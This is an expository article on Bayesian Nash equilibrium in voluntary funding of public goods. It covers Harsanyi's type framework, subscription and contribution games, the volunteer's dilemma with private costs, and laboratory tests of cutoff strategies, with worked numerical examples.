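# Bayesian Nash equilibrium in public-goods and funding games with private budgets and valuations

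## Types, beliefs and the equilibrium condition

A public good, such as a flood wall or a public radio programme, is something everyone can enjoy once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it. When it depends on voluntary gifts, each donor chooses an amount while knowing little about what the others can afford or how much they want the good. Game theorists analyse such decisions using Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The Bayesian version extends this idea to players who each know something the others do not.

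Donors can free ride even when they know everything about one another. Suppose ten neighbours can pay for a night patrol, and each dollar they put into it is worth 30 cents to every one of them. A dollar then yields 3 dollars of benefit across the street, but the neighbour who gives it gets back only 30 cents and benefits from the others' gifts in any case. A neighbour who considers only their own costs and benefits therefore gives nothing. Voluntary gifts generally buy less of a public good than the donors would jointly want.

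Some public goods, such as bridges, have a fixed cost and are not provided unless donations cover it. Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi (1998), in *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information*, distinguish two ways of raising the money. In a subscription game, donors get their pledges back if the total falls short, whereas in a contribution game they lose them. The paper's example of a subscription is an offer by the governor of Wisconsin of 27 million dollars in state bonds towards a 72-million-dollar basketball arena, on condition that private donors raised the other 45 million. Volunteers who work on a project that is never finished are in a contribution game, because their hours cannot be returned.

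Free riding is less of a problem for fixed-cost projects, at least when donors know one another's values. If the others' pledges leave a gap that a donor would rather fill than lose the project, that donor is worse off holding back. According to Menezes and colleagues, research in the 1980s found that voluntary giving can in that case pay for a worthwhile project, with or without refunds, although bad equilibria also exist. They asked how much of this result holds when donors' values are private.

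### Ignorance as a chance move

If neither of two donors, Ann and Ben, knows how much the other wants the project, Ann's best gift depends on what Ben will give, and therefore on what she thinks he wants. Ben's gift depends in turn on what he thinks she wants. So she needs a belief about his belief about her, then a belief about his belief about her belief about him, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information, in which some players lack full knowledge of the rules, such as the other players' payoffs or the moves open to them.

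Harsanyi solved this by adding a chance move at the start of the game. Nature, a fictitious player with no interests of its own, draws the unknown facts about every player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then sees only the part of the draw that concerns them, which is called the player's *type*. Harsanyi illustrated this with a price war between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. He put four chance moves before the firms' decisions. Two fix each firm's costs and resources, and two fix how much each firm finds out about its rival. A type can therefore include what a player has heard about the others as well as the player's own budget or valuation.

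The regress goes away because one distribution now determines the beliefs at every level. Ann can use it to work out both her own beliefs about Ben and what each possible type of Ben believes about her. The result is a game of complete but imperfect information, which game theory already had methods to analyze. The rules, including the chance move, are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on), but the players do not observe everything that happened earlier in the game, just as card players do not see each other's hands.

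Private budgets need one more step, because a budget limits what a donor can do rather than what the donor wants. Harsanyi argued that ignorance of another player's options reduces to ignorance of that player's payoffs. The modeller lets Ben give 500 dollars even when he has only 300, but makes the payoff from that choice so low that he never makes it. Private incomes and private valuations then fit into the same framework, as do other traits. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988), by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal, treats a fixed-cost public good as a Bayesian game in which people do not know how altruistic the others are.

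Harsanyi also gives a reading that does not require a literal lottery. Under this reading, the players come at random from populations that mix different types, and the distribution is the one an outside observer would use with all the information common to the players and none of their private information. In a town's funding appeal, this observer might have seen the published income figures but nobody's bank statement.

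A *common prior* is a probability distribution over all types, known to all players, from which each player derives their beliefs by conditioning on their own type. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) distinguished "consistent" games, which have a common prior, from "inconsistent" games, which do not, and showed that the prior in a consistent game is essentially unique. The common prior is thus a substantive assumption, and doubts about it are relevant to when an equilibrium exists.

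### The condition, type by type

A game of voluntary giving with private information has n donors. Each donor i has a type tᵢ, and the common prior p assigns a probability to every list of types t = (t₁, …, tₙ). Each donor i chooses a contribution gᵢ and has a payoff function uᵢ that depends on all donors' contributions and types.

In the simplest case, the project has a fixed cost c and donor i's type is only their value for the project, vᵢ. If the gifts total at least c, donor i, who gives gᵢ, gets vᵢ − gᵢ in both subscription and contribution games. If the gifts total less than c, donor i gets 0 in a subscription game and −gᵢ in a contribution game. Menezes and colleagues add that donors do not get back any surplus above c.

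A donor derives beliefs from the prior by conditional probability. A donor of type tᵢ assigns the others' types t₋ᵢ a probability of p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) divided by the overall probability of tᵢ, where the subscript −i means "everyone except i". A donor's own type gives information about the others' types unless the draws are independent. For example, if people of similar income tend to live on the same street, a rich donor should expect rich neighbours.

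A *strategy* is a function from each possible type to a contribution. Ann's strategy specifies what she would give if she valued the project highly and what she would give if she did not, even though she knows which is true. Magazinnik's *Static Games of Incomplete Information* explains why her plan for the type she is not matters. Ben does not know Ann's type, so his choice depends on what she would do as each type, and her choice depends on his.

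Strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every donor i, every type tᵢ and every alternative contribution g,

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(g, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t).

The sum Σ runs over every combination of types t₋ᵢ that the other donors might have, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the probability of each combination for a donor whose own type is tᵢ. Donor i's payoff, uᵢ, depends on sᵢ(tᵢ), the gift that donor i's strategy prescribes for type tᵢ; on s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), the gifts that the other donors' strategies prescribe for their types; and on t, the list of all donors' types. The right-hand side is the same except that g, any other gift the donor could make, replaces sᵢ(tᵢ). The inequality therefore means that a donor of this type expects an average payoff from following the strategy at least as large as from making any other gift, given that the other donors keep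 to their strategies. If types vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

Under this condition, Ann does not know Ben's value or what he will give, but she knows his strategy, which is what he would give for each value he might have. Lecture slides from Bocconi University (2023) describe players as somehow able to "divinate" one another's decision functions. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires no less, since each player correctly anticipates the others' choices, but the requirement is easier to overlook in the Bayesian case.

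### A project worth 0 or 1

Menezes and colleagues open with an example that can be worked out by hand. Two donors each value a project at 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The project costs more than 1 but less than 2, say 1.5, so neither donor would pay for it alone, and it is worth having only if both value it at 1.

Suppose first that both donors value the project at 1 and that both know this. If each gives 0.75, each gains 0.25. Neither wants to give less, since the project would then fail, and neither wants to give more. The same reasoning makes every split of the 1.5 in which nobody pays more than 1 an equilibrium, from 0.5 and 1 to 1 and 0.5. Both giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because either donor would then have to pay 1.5 alone for something worth 1. A subscription game has further equilibria in which both donors pledge less than 0.5 and the project fails.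 Closing the gap would cost either of them more than 1, and their pledges are refunded. Without refunds these are not equilibria, since a donor whose gift is going to be lost does better to keep it.

Now make the values private, and consider the strategy "pledge 0.75 if the project is worth 1 to you, and nothing if it is worth 0". Let Ben follow it. From Ann's side he then pledges 0.75 with probability one half and zero otherwise. If Ann values the project at 1, her options look like this:

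| Ann's pledge | Chance that the project goes ahead | Expected gain with refunds | Expected gain without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With refunds, 0.75 is her best pledge. She gains 0.25 in the half of cases where Ben also pledges and loses nothing in the other half. Pledges between the rows do no better, because the chance of success jumps only at 0.75 and at 1.5. If Ann values the project at 0, pledging nothing is a best response, since she would lose any pledge that helped to build it. Neither of her types can gain by changing her pledge, and by symmetry the same is true of Ben's types, so the strategy is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the subscription game.

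Uneven splits are also equilibria. For example, Ann can pledge 1 and Ben 0.5, each only when the project is worth 1 to them. Ann then breaks even and Ben expects to gain 0.25. Both players always pledging zero is an equilibrium too, but Menezes and colleagues set it aside because it uses weakly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. If the project is worth 1 to Ann and Ben never pledges more than it is worth to him, it is never built when she pledges zero, while pledging 0.75 gains her something whenever he pledges at least 0.75 and costs her nothing otherwise.

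Without refunds, both donors give zero whatever their values. A donor who values the project at 1 and gives 0.75 receives it half of the time but always pays, for an average loss of 0.25. Smaller gifts don't work either. A donor who values the project at 0 gives nothing, so half of the time the other donor would have to pay the whole 1.5, which is more than the project is worth to them. The project can therefore go ahead at most half of the time, so its expected value to either donor is at most 0.5, and neither will give more than that. Two gifts of 0.5 total 1, which is less than the cost, so any gift would be wasted. Menezes and colleagues state the result for pure strategies, where each type settles on one amount. The bound of 0.5 applies to any gift made with positive probability, so the result also holds for randomised strategies.

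This result depends heavily on the probability of one half. If each donor instead values the project at 1 with probability q, a pledge of 0.75 with refunds earns 0.25q on average, which is positive for any q above zero. Without refunds it earns q − 0.75, so the strategy is an equilibrium only if q is at least 0.75. Below that, by the earlier argument, neither donor gives more than q, so two gifts cannot reach 1.5 and the only equilibrium is for both to give zero. Both games can therefore fund the project when donors are certain that they both value it (q = 1), but only the subscription game can fund it when q is below 0.75.

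### Private information and randomising

The example separates two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first, between complete and incomplete information, concerns what the donors know. Under complete information, everyone's payoffs and budgets are common knowledge. Under incomplete information, each donor knows their own type and has only a probability distribution over the others' types. The second distinction is between pure strategies, which pick one contribution for each type, and mixed strategies, which randomise over contributions.

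Donors can randomise even when they have no private information. Suppose that both donors are known to value the project at 1, that there are no refunds, and that each gives 0.75 with probability three quarters and nothing otherwise. Ann then expects 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 from giving 0.75 and 0 from giving nothing, while every other amount gives her an expected loss. She is therefore willing to randomise in this way, and so is Ben. In the subscription game with private values, each donor pledges half of the time without randomising, because the donor's value determines the pledge. Private information and randomising can also occur together. With q = 0.9 and no refunds, donors who value the project at 1 can give 0.75 with probability five sixths, because 0.9 times five sixths is again three quarters. In all three cases Ann's decision depends on the overall chance that Ben gives, but she is uncertain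 for a different reason in each.

### A Nash equilibrium of a larger game

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players choose whole functions. In the example with refunds, suppose that donors can pledge only 0 or 0.75 and choose their functions before learning their values. Each donor has four functions to choose from: never pledge, pledge only at value 1, pledge only at value 0, and always pledge. If Ben picks "pledge only at value 1", Ann's expected gains from the four, averaged over her own possible values, are 0, 0.0625, −0.1875 and −0.125, in that order. Her best reply is the function Ben chose, so the pair is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a four-by-four game without private information.

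The figure of 0.0625 is half of 0.125 because Ann has a value of 1 only half of the time. The two descriptions agree because her average over both values is a weighted sum of what each of her types expects, and each type's pledge affects only its own term. The sum is therefore as large as possible exactly when every term with a positive weight is. The only exception is a type of probability zero, which could make a worse pledge without lowering the average. Harsanyi proved in general, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the chance move yields an equilibrium of the original game, and conversely.

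Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi another way to reach the same result, in which each type is a separate player who chooses a single pledge. The example then has four players: Ann at value 0, Ann at value 1, and two Bens. After all four choose, a lottery picks one Ann and one Ben whose pledges count, and the other two receive nothing. Harsanyi saw an advantage in this version because no one has to choose a strategy before learning their own type. He had found that treating players as if they commit in advance can mislead when they can bargain and make binding agreements. Donors who pledge separately and at the same time make no such agreements, so either version can be used for them.

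### Two notions of efficiency

Private information makes it less obvious which standard to judge these equilibria by. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six standards, which differ in when they assess people's welfare and in whether they recognise incentive constraints, the limits that arise because people will act on their private information only as it suits them. Two matter most for funding games. An outcome is *ex post efficient* if the donors get the good at the level that would be best if all types were known. A funding rule is *interim incentive efficient* if no other rule that satisfies the incentive constraints makes some type better off and no type worse off, judged when donors know their own types but not yet the others'.

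In the 0-or-1 example, the subscription equilibrium with pledges of 0.75 is ex post efficient because the project goes ahead exactly when both donors value it at 1. This result depends on there being only two possible values, and Menezes and colleagues show that it fails once values can lie anywhere in a range. The contribution game is not ex post efficient even in this example, since in one case out of four it forgoes a project worth 2 that costs 1.5. This loss is avoidable even with private information, because refunds would raise the expected gain of a donor with value 1 from 0 to 0.125 without changing that of a donor with value 0.

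## A job that one volunteer can do, with private costs

The project in the 0-or-1 example needed money from both donors. Other shared jobs, such as reporting a broken street light, need only one person. Everyone wants the job done but would rather somebody else did it. Suppose Ann and Ben decide at the same time whether to act. Each gains 1 if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts bears a cost. If both act, both bear a cost, and the second effort adds nothing. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

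### When both costs are known

If both costs are below 1 and common knowledge, there are two pure equilibria, one in which only Ann acts and one in which only Ben acts. The one who acts gets 1 minus their cost, which is better than leaving the job undone, and the other gets 1 without acting.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Ann will randomise only if acting and waiting give her the same expected payoff. Acting gives her 1 minus her cost. Waiting gives her 1 if Ben acts and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff from waiting is Ben's probability of acting. Ben must therefore act with probability 1 minus Ann's cost, and Ann with probability 1 minus Ben's. If the job costs Ann 0.2 and Ben 0.6, Ann acts with probability 0.4 and Ben with probability 0.8, so Ben acts twice as often even though his cost is higher.

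### The cutoff with private costs

Now suppose each player knows only their own cost, which is their type, and believes that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2 (a uniform distribution). If Ben acts with probability P, Ann gets 1 − c by acting at cost c, and P on average by waiting. She should therefore act if and only if c is at most 1 − P, the chance that Ben does not act, and the same rule applies to Ben with the roles reversed. Ann's cost has no effect on Ben's behaviour, so her best reply to anything he might do has this form. This is a *cutoff strategy*, in which a player contributes a set amount if their type is on the favourable side of a threshold and nothing otherwise.

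Suppose both use the same cutoff c\*. Ben's cost is at most c\* with probability c\*/2, so the chance that he does not act is 1 − c\*/2. Ann's cutoff must equal that chance:

c\* = 1 − c\*/2, which gives c\* = 2/3.

If Ann's cost is 0.6, she gets 0.4 by acting and 1/3 by waiting, so she acts. If her cost is 0.7, she gets 0.3 by acting, so she waits.

No other equilibrium exists. Ann's cutoff a and Ben's cutoff b must satisfy a = 1 − b/2 and b = 1 − a/2, and the only solution is a = b = 2/3. Ann always leaving the job to Ben is not an equilibrium, because Ben would act only when his cost was below 1, which is half of the time, and Ann would then prefer to act whenever her cost was below 1/2. The result depends on a common prior, since two people with different beliefs about each other's costs can have different cutoffs.

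The table splits the possible pairs of costs into four cases. The last column assumes that Ann and Ben see both costs before they decide, and that they play a pure equilibrium.

| Costs | Probability | Private costs | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at most 2/3 | 1/9 | Both act, one of them needlessly | One acts |
| Only one at most 2/3 | 4/9 | The person with the lower cost acts | One acts |
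| Both above 2/3, at least one below 1 | 7/36 | Nobody acts | One acts |
| Both above 1 | 1/4 | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |

Someone does the job with probability 5/9 when costs are private and 3/4 when they are known. If Ann and Ben maximised their joint gain, one of them would always act, because the job is worth 2 to them together and never costs more than that. Free riding therefore remains even when costs are known, and it accounts for all of the last row. Private information adds the third row, where at least one neighbour would act if sure that the other would not, but prefers to take the chance that the other will. Even if Ann and Ben play the mixed equilibrium whenever both known costs are below 1, someone does the job with probability 11/16, still more than 5/9.

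Private information also causes the duplicated effort in the first row. Because of these two failures, Ann and Ben each expect to gain 4/9 from the game with private costs, compared with an average of 2/3 if the person with the lower cost always acted. Unlike the mixed equilibrium, the cutoff rule ensures that when exactly one person acts, it is the one with the lower cost.

### Randomising as private information

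The mixed equilibrium with known costs is hard to interpret as a description of behaviour. Ann is indifferent between acting and waiting, so she has no reason to choose the exact probability that makes Ben indifferent, as the equilibrium requires. Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem addresses this problem. Real people's payoffs always vary a little in ways that others cannot see. With that variation in the model, players can follow pure strategies that look random to others, and their behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium as the variation shrinks.

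The volunteer's dilemma shows how this works. If both costs are known to be 0.3, Ann and Ben each act with probability 0.7 in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose instead that each cost is private and uniform between 0.3 − e and 0.3 + e. The cutoff must again equal the chance that the other person does not act, and solving that equation gives

c\* = (0.3 + e)/(1 + 2e), with each person acting with probability (0.7 + e)/(1 + 2e).

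That probability is 0.643 when e = 0.2, 0.667 when e = 0.1 and 0.696 when e = 0.01, and it tends to 0.7 as e goes to zero. For each of these values of e, everyone strictly prefers either acting or waiting, except someone whose cost is exactly at the cutoff. Ben cannot see which side of the cutoff Ann's cost is on, so from his point of view she acts with probability about 0.7.

Purification does not determine which equilibrium is played. With costs between 0.2 and 0.4, it is still an equilibrium for Ann always to act and Ben never to, because her cost is certain to be below 1. The wide range from 0 to 2 removed such equilibria because neither neighbour could be relied on to act. Harsanyi's proof assumes that the private variations are independent across players, and the theorem holds only for almost all games. It can fail when a mixed equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy, because a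 player will avoid that strategy if there is even a small chance that it will do worse.

### More than two people

With three people, each compares their cost with the chance that neither of the other two acts. For costs uniform on 0 to 2 the condition is c\* = (1 − c\*/2)², so the cutoff is about 0.536. Each person acts with probability 0.268, and someone does the job with probability 0.608. For n people whose costs have the cumulative distribution F, so that F(c) is the probability of a cost of at most c, the condition is

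c\* = (1 − F(c\*))ⁿ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the chance that all n − 1 others stay out. Both this chance and the cutoff fall as n grows, so people in larger groups are less willing to act. How group size affects the chance that the job gets done depends on how much costs vary, as a comparison with a known cost of 0.5 for everybody shows.

| Group size | Known cost 0.5: each acts | Known cost 0.5: job done | Private costs 0 to 2: each acts | Private costs 0 to 2: job done |
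|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 33% | 56% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% | 27% | 61% |
| 10 | 7% | 54% | 14% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 2.9% | 94% |

The known-cost columns describe the mixed equilibrium in which everyone acts with the same probability. In that equilibrium, the chance that all the others stay out must equal 0.5 whatever the group size, so a large group fails about half the time. When costs are private and can be close to zero, a larger group is more likely to include somebody whose cost is near zero, and the chance of failure falls along with the cutoff. Private costs that vary little give results similar to known costs. If they are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, two people succeed 75% of the time and three people 68%, and the success rate approaches 60% as the group grows.

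Nöldeke and Peña (2020) report in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that Johnson (2002) found the same ambiguity in a volunteer's dilemma with private costs and benefits. Johnson also found that each player's expected payoff always rises with group size, whereas it does not change when costs are known.

The known-cost theory predicts that in larger groups each person volunteers less and the group is less likely to get the good. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes both predictions as fairly robust, but experiments usually confirm only the first. Private differences between subjects may be the reason, since the last column of the table combines less volunteering with more success.

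### Projects that need several volunteers

Many projects need more than one contributor. Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984) analyses a game in which each of n people either contributes a fixed amount or does not, and the group gets the good if at least k contribute. All players know everyone's values and costs. With or without refunds, it is an equilibrium for exactly k people to contribute, because each contribution is needed and any further one would be wasted. Refunds keep all the pure equilibria and, as in the 0-or-1 example, add others in which too few people pledge and the pledges are returned.

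Pure equilibria require people to know who the k contributors are. If nothing distinguishes them, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which everyone contributes with the same probability p. Take the benefit as 1 and the cost as c, without refunds. A contribution matters only if exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 people contribute, so a person is indifferent when

c = C(n−1, k−1) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

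where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from n − 1. With k = 1 this is the volunteer's condition again. When k is between 1 and n, the right-hand side is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1 and peaks between them, so there are two solutions if the cost is below the peak and none if it is above. It is also always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. For example, if two out of four people must contribute at a cost of 0.2, the two solutions are about 0.08 and 0.69.

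Nöldeke and Peña study how these equilibria change as the group grows while k stays fixed at a value greater than one. They use the larger solution, which is stable under standard evolutionary dynamics, unlike the smaller one, and gives everyone the highest payoff of any equilibrium in which all contribute with the same probability. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups do less to further their common interests. Nöldeke and Peña prove that he was right about this game, in which each person's probability of contributing, the chance of success and the expected payoff all fall as the group grows. With k = 2 and a cost of 0.2, the chance of success is 96% in a group of three and 91% in a group of four, and it approaches 72% in very large groups.

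If the cost is too high for the number of contributors needed, this equilibrium disappears beyond a critical group size. With six contributors needed at a cost of 0.2, that size is 22, and in any larger group nobody contributes. If the cost is low enough, larger groups succeed less often even though the expected number of contributors, and so the total spending, goes up. With two contributors needed (k = 2), this happens in sufficiently large groups when the cost is below about 0.11.

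The choice of equilibrium matters here, because payoffs rise with group size at the smaller solution. Private information also matters, because larger groups can do better when costs or benefits are unknown, and Nöldeke and Peña see little hope of extending their arguments to such games.

### Unknown altruism

People in experiments often give even when nobody would give in the symmetric equilibrium with known values. In an experiment published in 1986 by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, seven people could each give 5 dollars or keep it, and everyone received 10 dollars if at least three gave. Because a gift cost half of the benefit, someone who cared only about money needed at least a 50% chance of being decisive, meaning that exactly two of the others gave. If the six others all give with the same probability, that chance is never more than 33%, so nobody gives in a symmetric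 equilibrium. In the experiment, 51% gave, and 64% gave when the project needed five contributors.

Social psychologists explained such choices through greed, fear and trust. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* replaces these terms with a private type, the satisfaction or "warm glow" that each person gets from contributing. A person with warm glow w contributes if c − w is at most the chance that their contribution is decisive. This is the volunteer's rule with the cost reduced by w, and the cutoff now applies to w. Anyone whose warm glow exceeds the cost contributes whatever the others do. If the project needs only one volunteer, the chance that the group includes such people makes everyone else less willing to contribute. If it needs several, that chance can make others more willing, because their contributions are less likely to be wasted on a project with too few contributors.

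Palfrey and Rosenthal found that existing experiments with all-or-nothing contributions supported the model. That support is limited because researchers cannot observe warm glow directly and must infer the distribution of types from the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

### Private costs in the laboratory

A cleaner test needs types that the experimenter controls. In *Testing game-theoretic models of free riding*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1990) gave each subject one token per round, worth a whole number of "francs" drawn uniformly at random from 1 to either 90 or 204, depending on the session. Subjects knew this distribution and their own token's value, but not the values of the others' tokens. Each chose whether to keep the token or spend it. If at least K of the N group members spent theirs, everyone in the group received a fixed benefit. Groups had three or four members, K was 1,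 2 or 3, and spent tokens were not refunded. Subjects exchanged their francs for cash and usually earned between 10 and 20 dollars. The token's value is the private cost of contributing, so in equilibrium a subject should spend it only if its value is at most the benefit times the probability that exactly K − 1 others spend theirs.

Average earnings were very close to the theory's predictions. A regression of actual on predicted earnings had a slope of 1.045 and an intercept of −0.054, statistically indistinguishable from 1 and 0, and explained 95% of the variation. The theory predicted individual decisions much less accurately. Both findings can hold because mistakes near a cutoff reduce earnings only slightly. In the game between Ann and Ben, if Ann acts at a cost of 0.7 when she should have waited, she gets 0.3 instead of 0.333.

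Contribution rates also differed from the theory's predictions. For the payoffs used with groups of three, the theory predicted that fewer people would contribute as K rose from 1 to 2 and again from 2 to 3. Instead, more people contributed at K = 2 than at K = 1, and fewer at K = 3. Palfrey and Rosenthal compared several explanations, including risk aversion, altruism and cooperation, and concluded that the only one that fitted the data was that subjects slightly overestimated how often others would contribute.

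A calculation with made-up payoffs shows why optimism has this effect. With three people, a benefit of 1 and costs uniform between 0 and 1.5, the equilibrium with the most giving has a contribution rate of 31% when K = 1, 25% when K = 2 and zero when K = 3. If everyone overestimates the others' contribution rate by 10 percentage points, the rates become 27%, 33% and 1%, rising and then falling as in the experiment. When one volunteer is enough, people who expect others to act see less need to act themselves, but when two are needed, the same expectation makes them think their own contribution is more likely to complete the pair.

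In many public-goods experiments the selfish choice is to give nothing, so subjects can err only by giving too much, and every mistake looks like generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) note that giving above the prediction is small or absent in experiments where subjects can err in both directions, as they can when the prediction is a cutoff.

A second experiment, reported in Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (1991), used groups of three with private endowments, in which everyone benefited if at least two members contributed. When subjects chose simultaneously without communicating, the data strongly supported the equilibrium. In another treatment, they could first send each other a yes-or-no message. These messages might help a group find the two members with the lowest costs of contributing, but each member has a reason to leave the job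 to the others. Subjects relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in the messages they sent, and the evidence for the equilibrium was mixed.

### A classroom version

One economics instructor published results from a class of 19 students who played 20 rounds of a similar game. Costs were uniform between 0 and 2 and the benefit was 1, as for Ann and Ben, but the number of contributors needed, K, changed from round to round, and students paid only if the project succeeded. With K = 1 a single contribution always succeeds, so refunds never apply and the round is an ordinary volunteer's dilemma, with a cutoff of 0.181 for 19 people. The equilibrium predicted that the one student with a cost below the cutoff would volunteer, but that student did not and five others did. With refunds the cutoff rises with K, from 0.413 at K = 5 to 0.627 at K = 10 and 1 at K = 19, where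 a student pays only if everybody else contributes too.

In the 19 rounds that needed at least one contributor, 299 of the 361 decisions matched the cutoffs. Of the 62 mistakes, 48 were contributions by students whose costs were too high, and 14 were failures to contribute. The class made 135 contributions where the theory predicted 101, and it provided the good in five rounds where the theory predicted that it would not. Some students apparently contributed whenever their cost was below 1, ignoring the chance that others would provide the good without them. The instructor suspected that refunds encouraged this, since a contribution to a failed project cost nothing, and reported that students' strategies improved in later rounds.

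## A fixed-cost project with refunds

In a fund drive, Ann and Ben can each pledge any amount, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma they could only act or wait. Suppose the project costs 1, and each values it at an amount drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each knows their own value but not the other's. They play the subscription game from the 0-or-1 example, but with a continuous range of types. The provider refunds the pledges if they total less than the cost and keeps any excess.

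Neither player would pay for the project alone, because it is never worth more than 1 to either. It is worth building when their values total at least 1. If each pair of values is a point in a unit square, the worthwhile pairs fill the half above the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the project is worth building half the time.

### The benchmark with known values

If Ann and Ben know both values and the total exceeds 1, the game has two kinds of equilibrium, as in the 0-or-1 example with known values. In one kind they split the cost, and in the other they pledge too little and the project fails.

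Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, looked for a principled way to rule out these failures. In their example, the project costs 1 and both donors value it at 0.6. A common test is whether an equilibrium survives a small chance that the other player makes a mistake. The equilibrium in which both donors pledge nothing can pass this test. If Ben's most likely mistake is to pledge the full 1, Ann does best to pledge nothing and enjoy the project at his expense. But a donor who values the project at 0.6 never gains by pledging 1, so this is an odd mistake to make. Once such dominated pledges are excluded, even as mistakes, Ben always pledges less than 0.6. Ann can then complete the project only by pledging more than 0.4, so a smaller pledge gains her nothing. The same holds for Ben, so the failures disappear.

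Bagnoli and Lipman prove this for any number of donors. When the total value exceeds the cost, the equilibria that survive are exactly those in which the project is built, the pledges add up to its cost and nobody pays more than their value. Many equilibria remain, but they differ only in how the donors split the cost.

The proof assumes that everyone knows everyone's value, and Bagnoli and Lipman warned that private information might lead donors to accept a lower chance of success in return for a smaller payment. They expected small amounts of private information to matter little. For example, if values are private but certain to lie between 0.5 and 0.7, both donors can pledge 0.5 and the project always goes ahead. The uncertainty is much greater when values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

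### A pledge that rises with value

Menezes and colleagues found an equilibrium of the uniform game in which donors who value the project more pledge more. The simplest case is a project that costs 1.

Suppose Ben's pledge is a straight-line function of his value, a + b·v. If Ann pledges x, the project goes ahead when Ben pledges at least 1 − x, which means that his value is at least (1 − x − a)/b. Because his value is uniform on 0 to 1, the chance of this is

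1 − (1 − x − a)/b = (x + a + b − 1)/b.

Ann, whose own value is v, gains v − x if the project goes ahead and nothing otherwise. Her expected gain is therefore

(v − x)(x + a + b − 1)/b.

The two brackets always add up to the same amount whatever x is, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting v − x equal to x + a + b − 1 gives

x = v/2 + (1 − a − b)/2.

Ann's best reply to a straight line is thus another straight line, with a slope of 1/2. If both donors use the same rule, b must be 1/2 and a must equal (1 − a − 1/2)/2, which gives a = 1/6. The pledge is

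1/6 + v/2.

This formula exceeds v when v is below 1/3, so it cannot apply to every value. The largest pledge it produces is 2/3, from a donor with a value of 1, so a pledge of less than 1/3 can never complete the project. A donor who values the project at less than 1/3 would have to pledge more than that value to have any chance of completing it. The equilibrium strategy is therefore to pledge 1/6 + v/2 at values of at least 1/3 and nothing at lower values.

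Leaving out the low-value donors does not change the calculation for the others. If Ben follows this strategy and Ann's value is 0.8, she has the following options.

| Ann's pledge | Chance that the project goes ahead | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 13% | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.100 |
| 0.567 | 47% | 0.109 |
| 0.6 | 53% | 0.107 |
| 0.667 | 67% | 0.089 |
| 1 | 100% | −0.200 |

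Ann's best pledge is the formula's 0.567. Ben's pledge jumps from 0 to 1/3 as his value crosses 1/3, so raising Ann's pledge above 2/3 costs her more without bringing in any more of Ben's types, until she pledges 1 and pays for everything.

Menezes and colleagues reached the formula through a condition that any strictly increasing equilibrium must satisfy, whatever the distribution of values. Write b(v) for the pledge at value v, and G(v) for the lowest value the other donor can have if the project is to go ahead. F is again the cumulative distribution of types, and f is its density. The condition is

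b′(v) = [G(v) − b(G(v))] · f(v)/(1 − F(v)).

The equation describes a donor with value G(v), whose pledge is just enough when the partner's value is v. Raising that pledge slightly costs the donor more whenever the project would have gone ahead anyway, which has probability 1 − F(v). It also completes the project when the partner's value is just below v, which gains the donor G(v) − b(G(v)). This is more likely if f(v) is large or if pledges rise slowly with value. In equilibrium, the expected cost equals the expected gain. In the uniform case, G(v) is 4/3 − v, the term in brackets is (1 − v)/2 and the fraction is 1/(1 − v), so the slope is 1/2, as before.

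### How often the project goes ahead

Two donors who follow this strategy pledge a total of 1/3 plus half the sum of their values. This total reaches 1 only if their values add up to at least 4/3.

Menezes and colleagues illustrate the failure with two donors who each value the project at 1/2. Each pledges 5/12, so the pledges total 5/6 and the project fails. No surplus is lost, because the project's total value equals its cost of 1. If both values are 0.6, each donor pledges 7/15, and a project worth 1.2 fails because the pledges fall 1/15 short. In Bagnoli and Lipman's analysis, where values are known, the same two donors always fund the project.

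In the square of possible values, the pairs that total at least 4/3 form a triangle in the top corner with two sides of length 2/3. Its area is 2/9, so the project goes ahead about 22% of the time. The worthwhile pairs have an area of 1/2, so the donors fund 4/9 of worthwhile projects.

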